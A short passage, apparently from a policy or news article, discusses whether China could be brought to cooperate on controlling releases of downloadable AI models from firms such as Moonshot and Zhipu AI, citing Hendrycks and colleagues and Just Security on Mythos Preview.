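American oversight also does not bind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu AI, whose models Russia, Iran and North Korea can download. Controlling those releases would require China's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate out of self-interest, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to Just Security, Mythos Preview gives China a similar incentive, because Chinese companies had no early access to it for defence and their software will also be vulnerable when such models spread.
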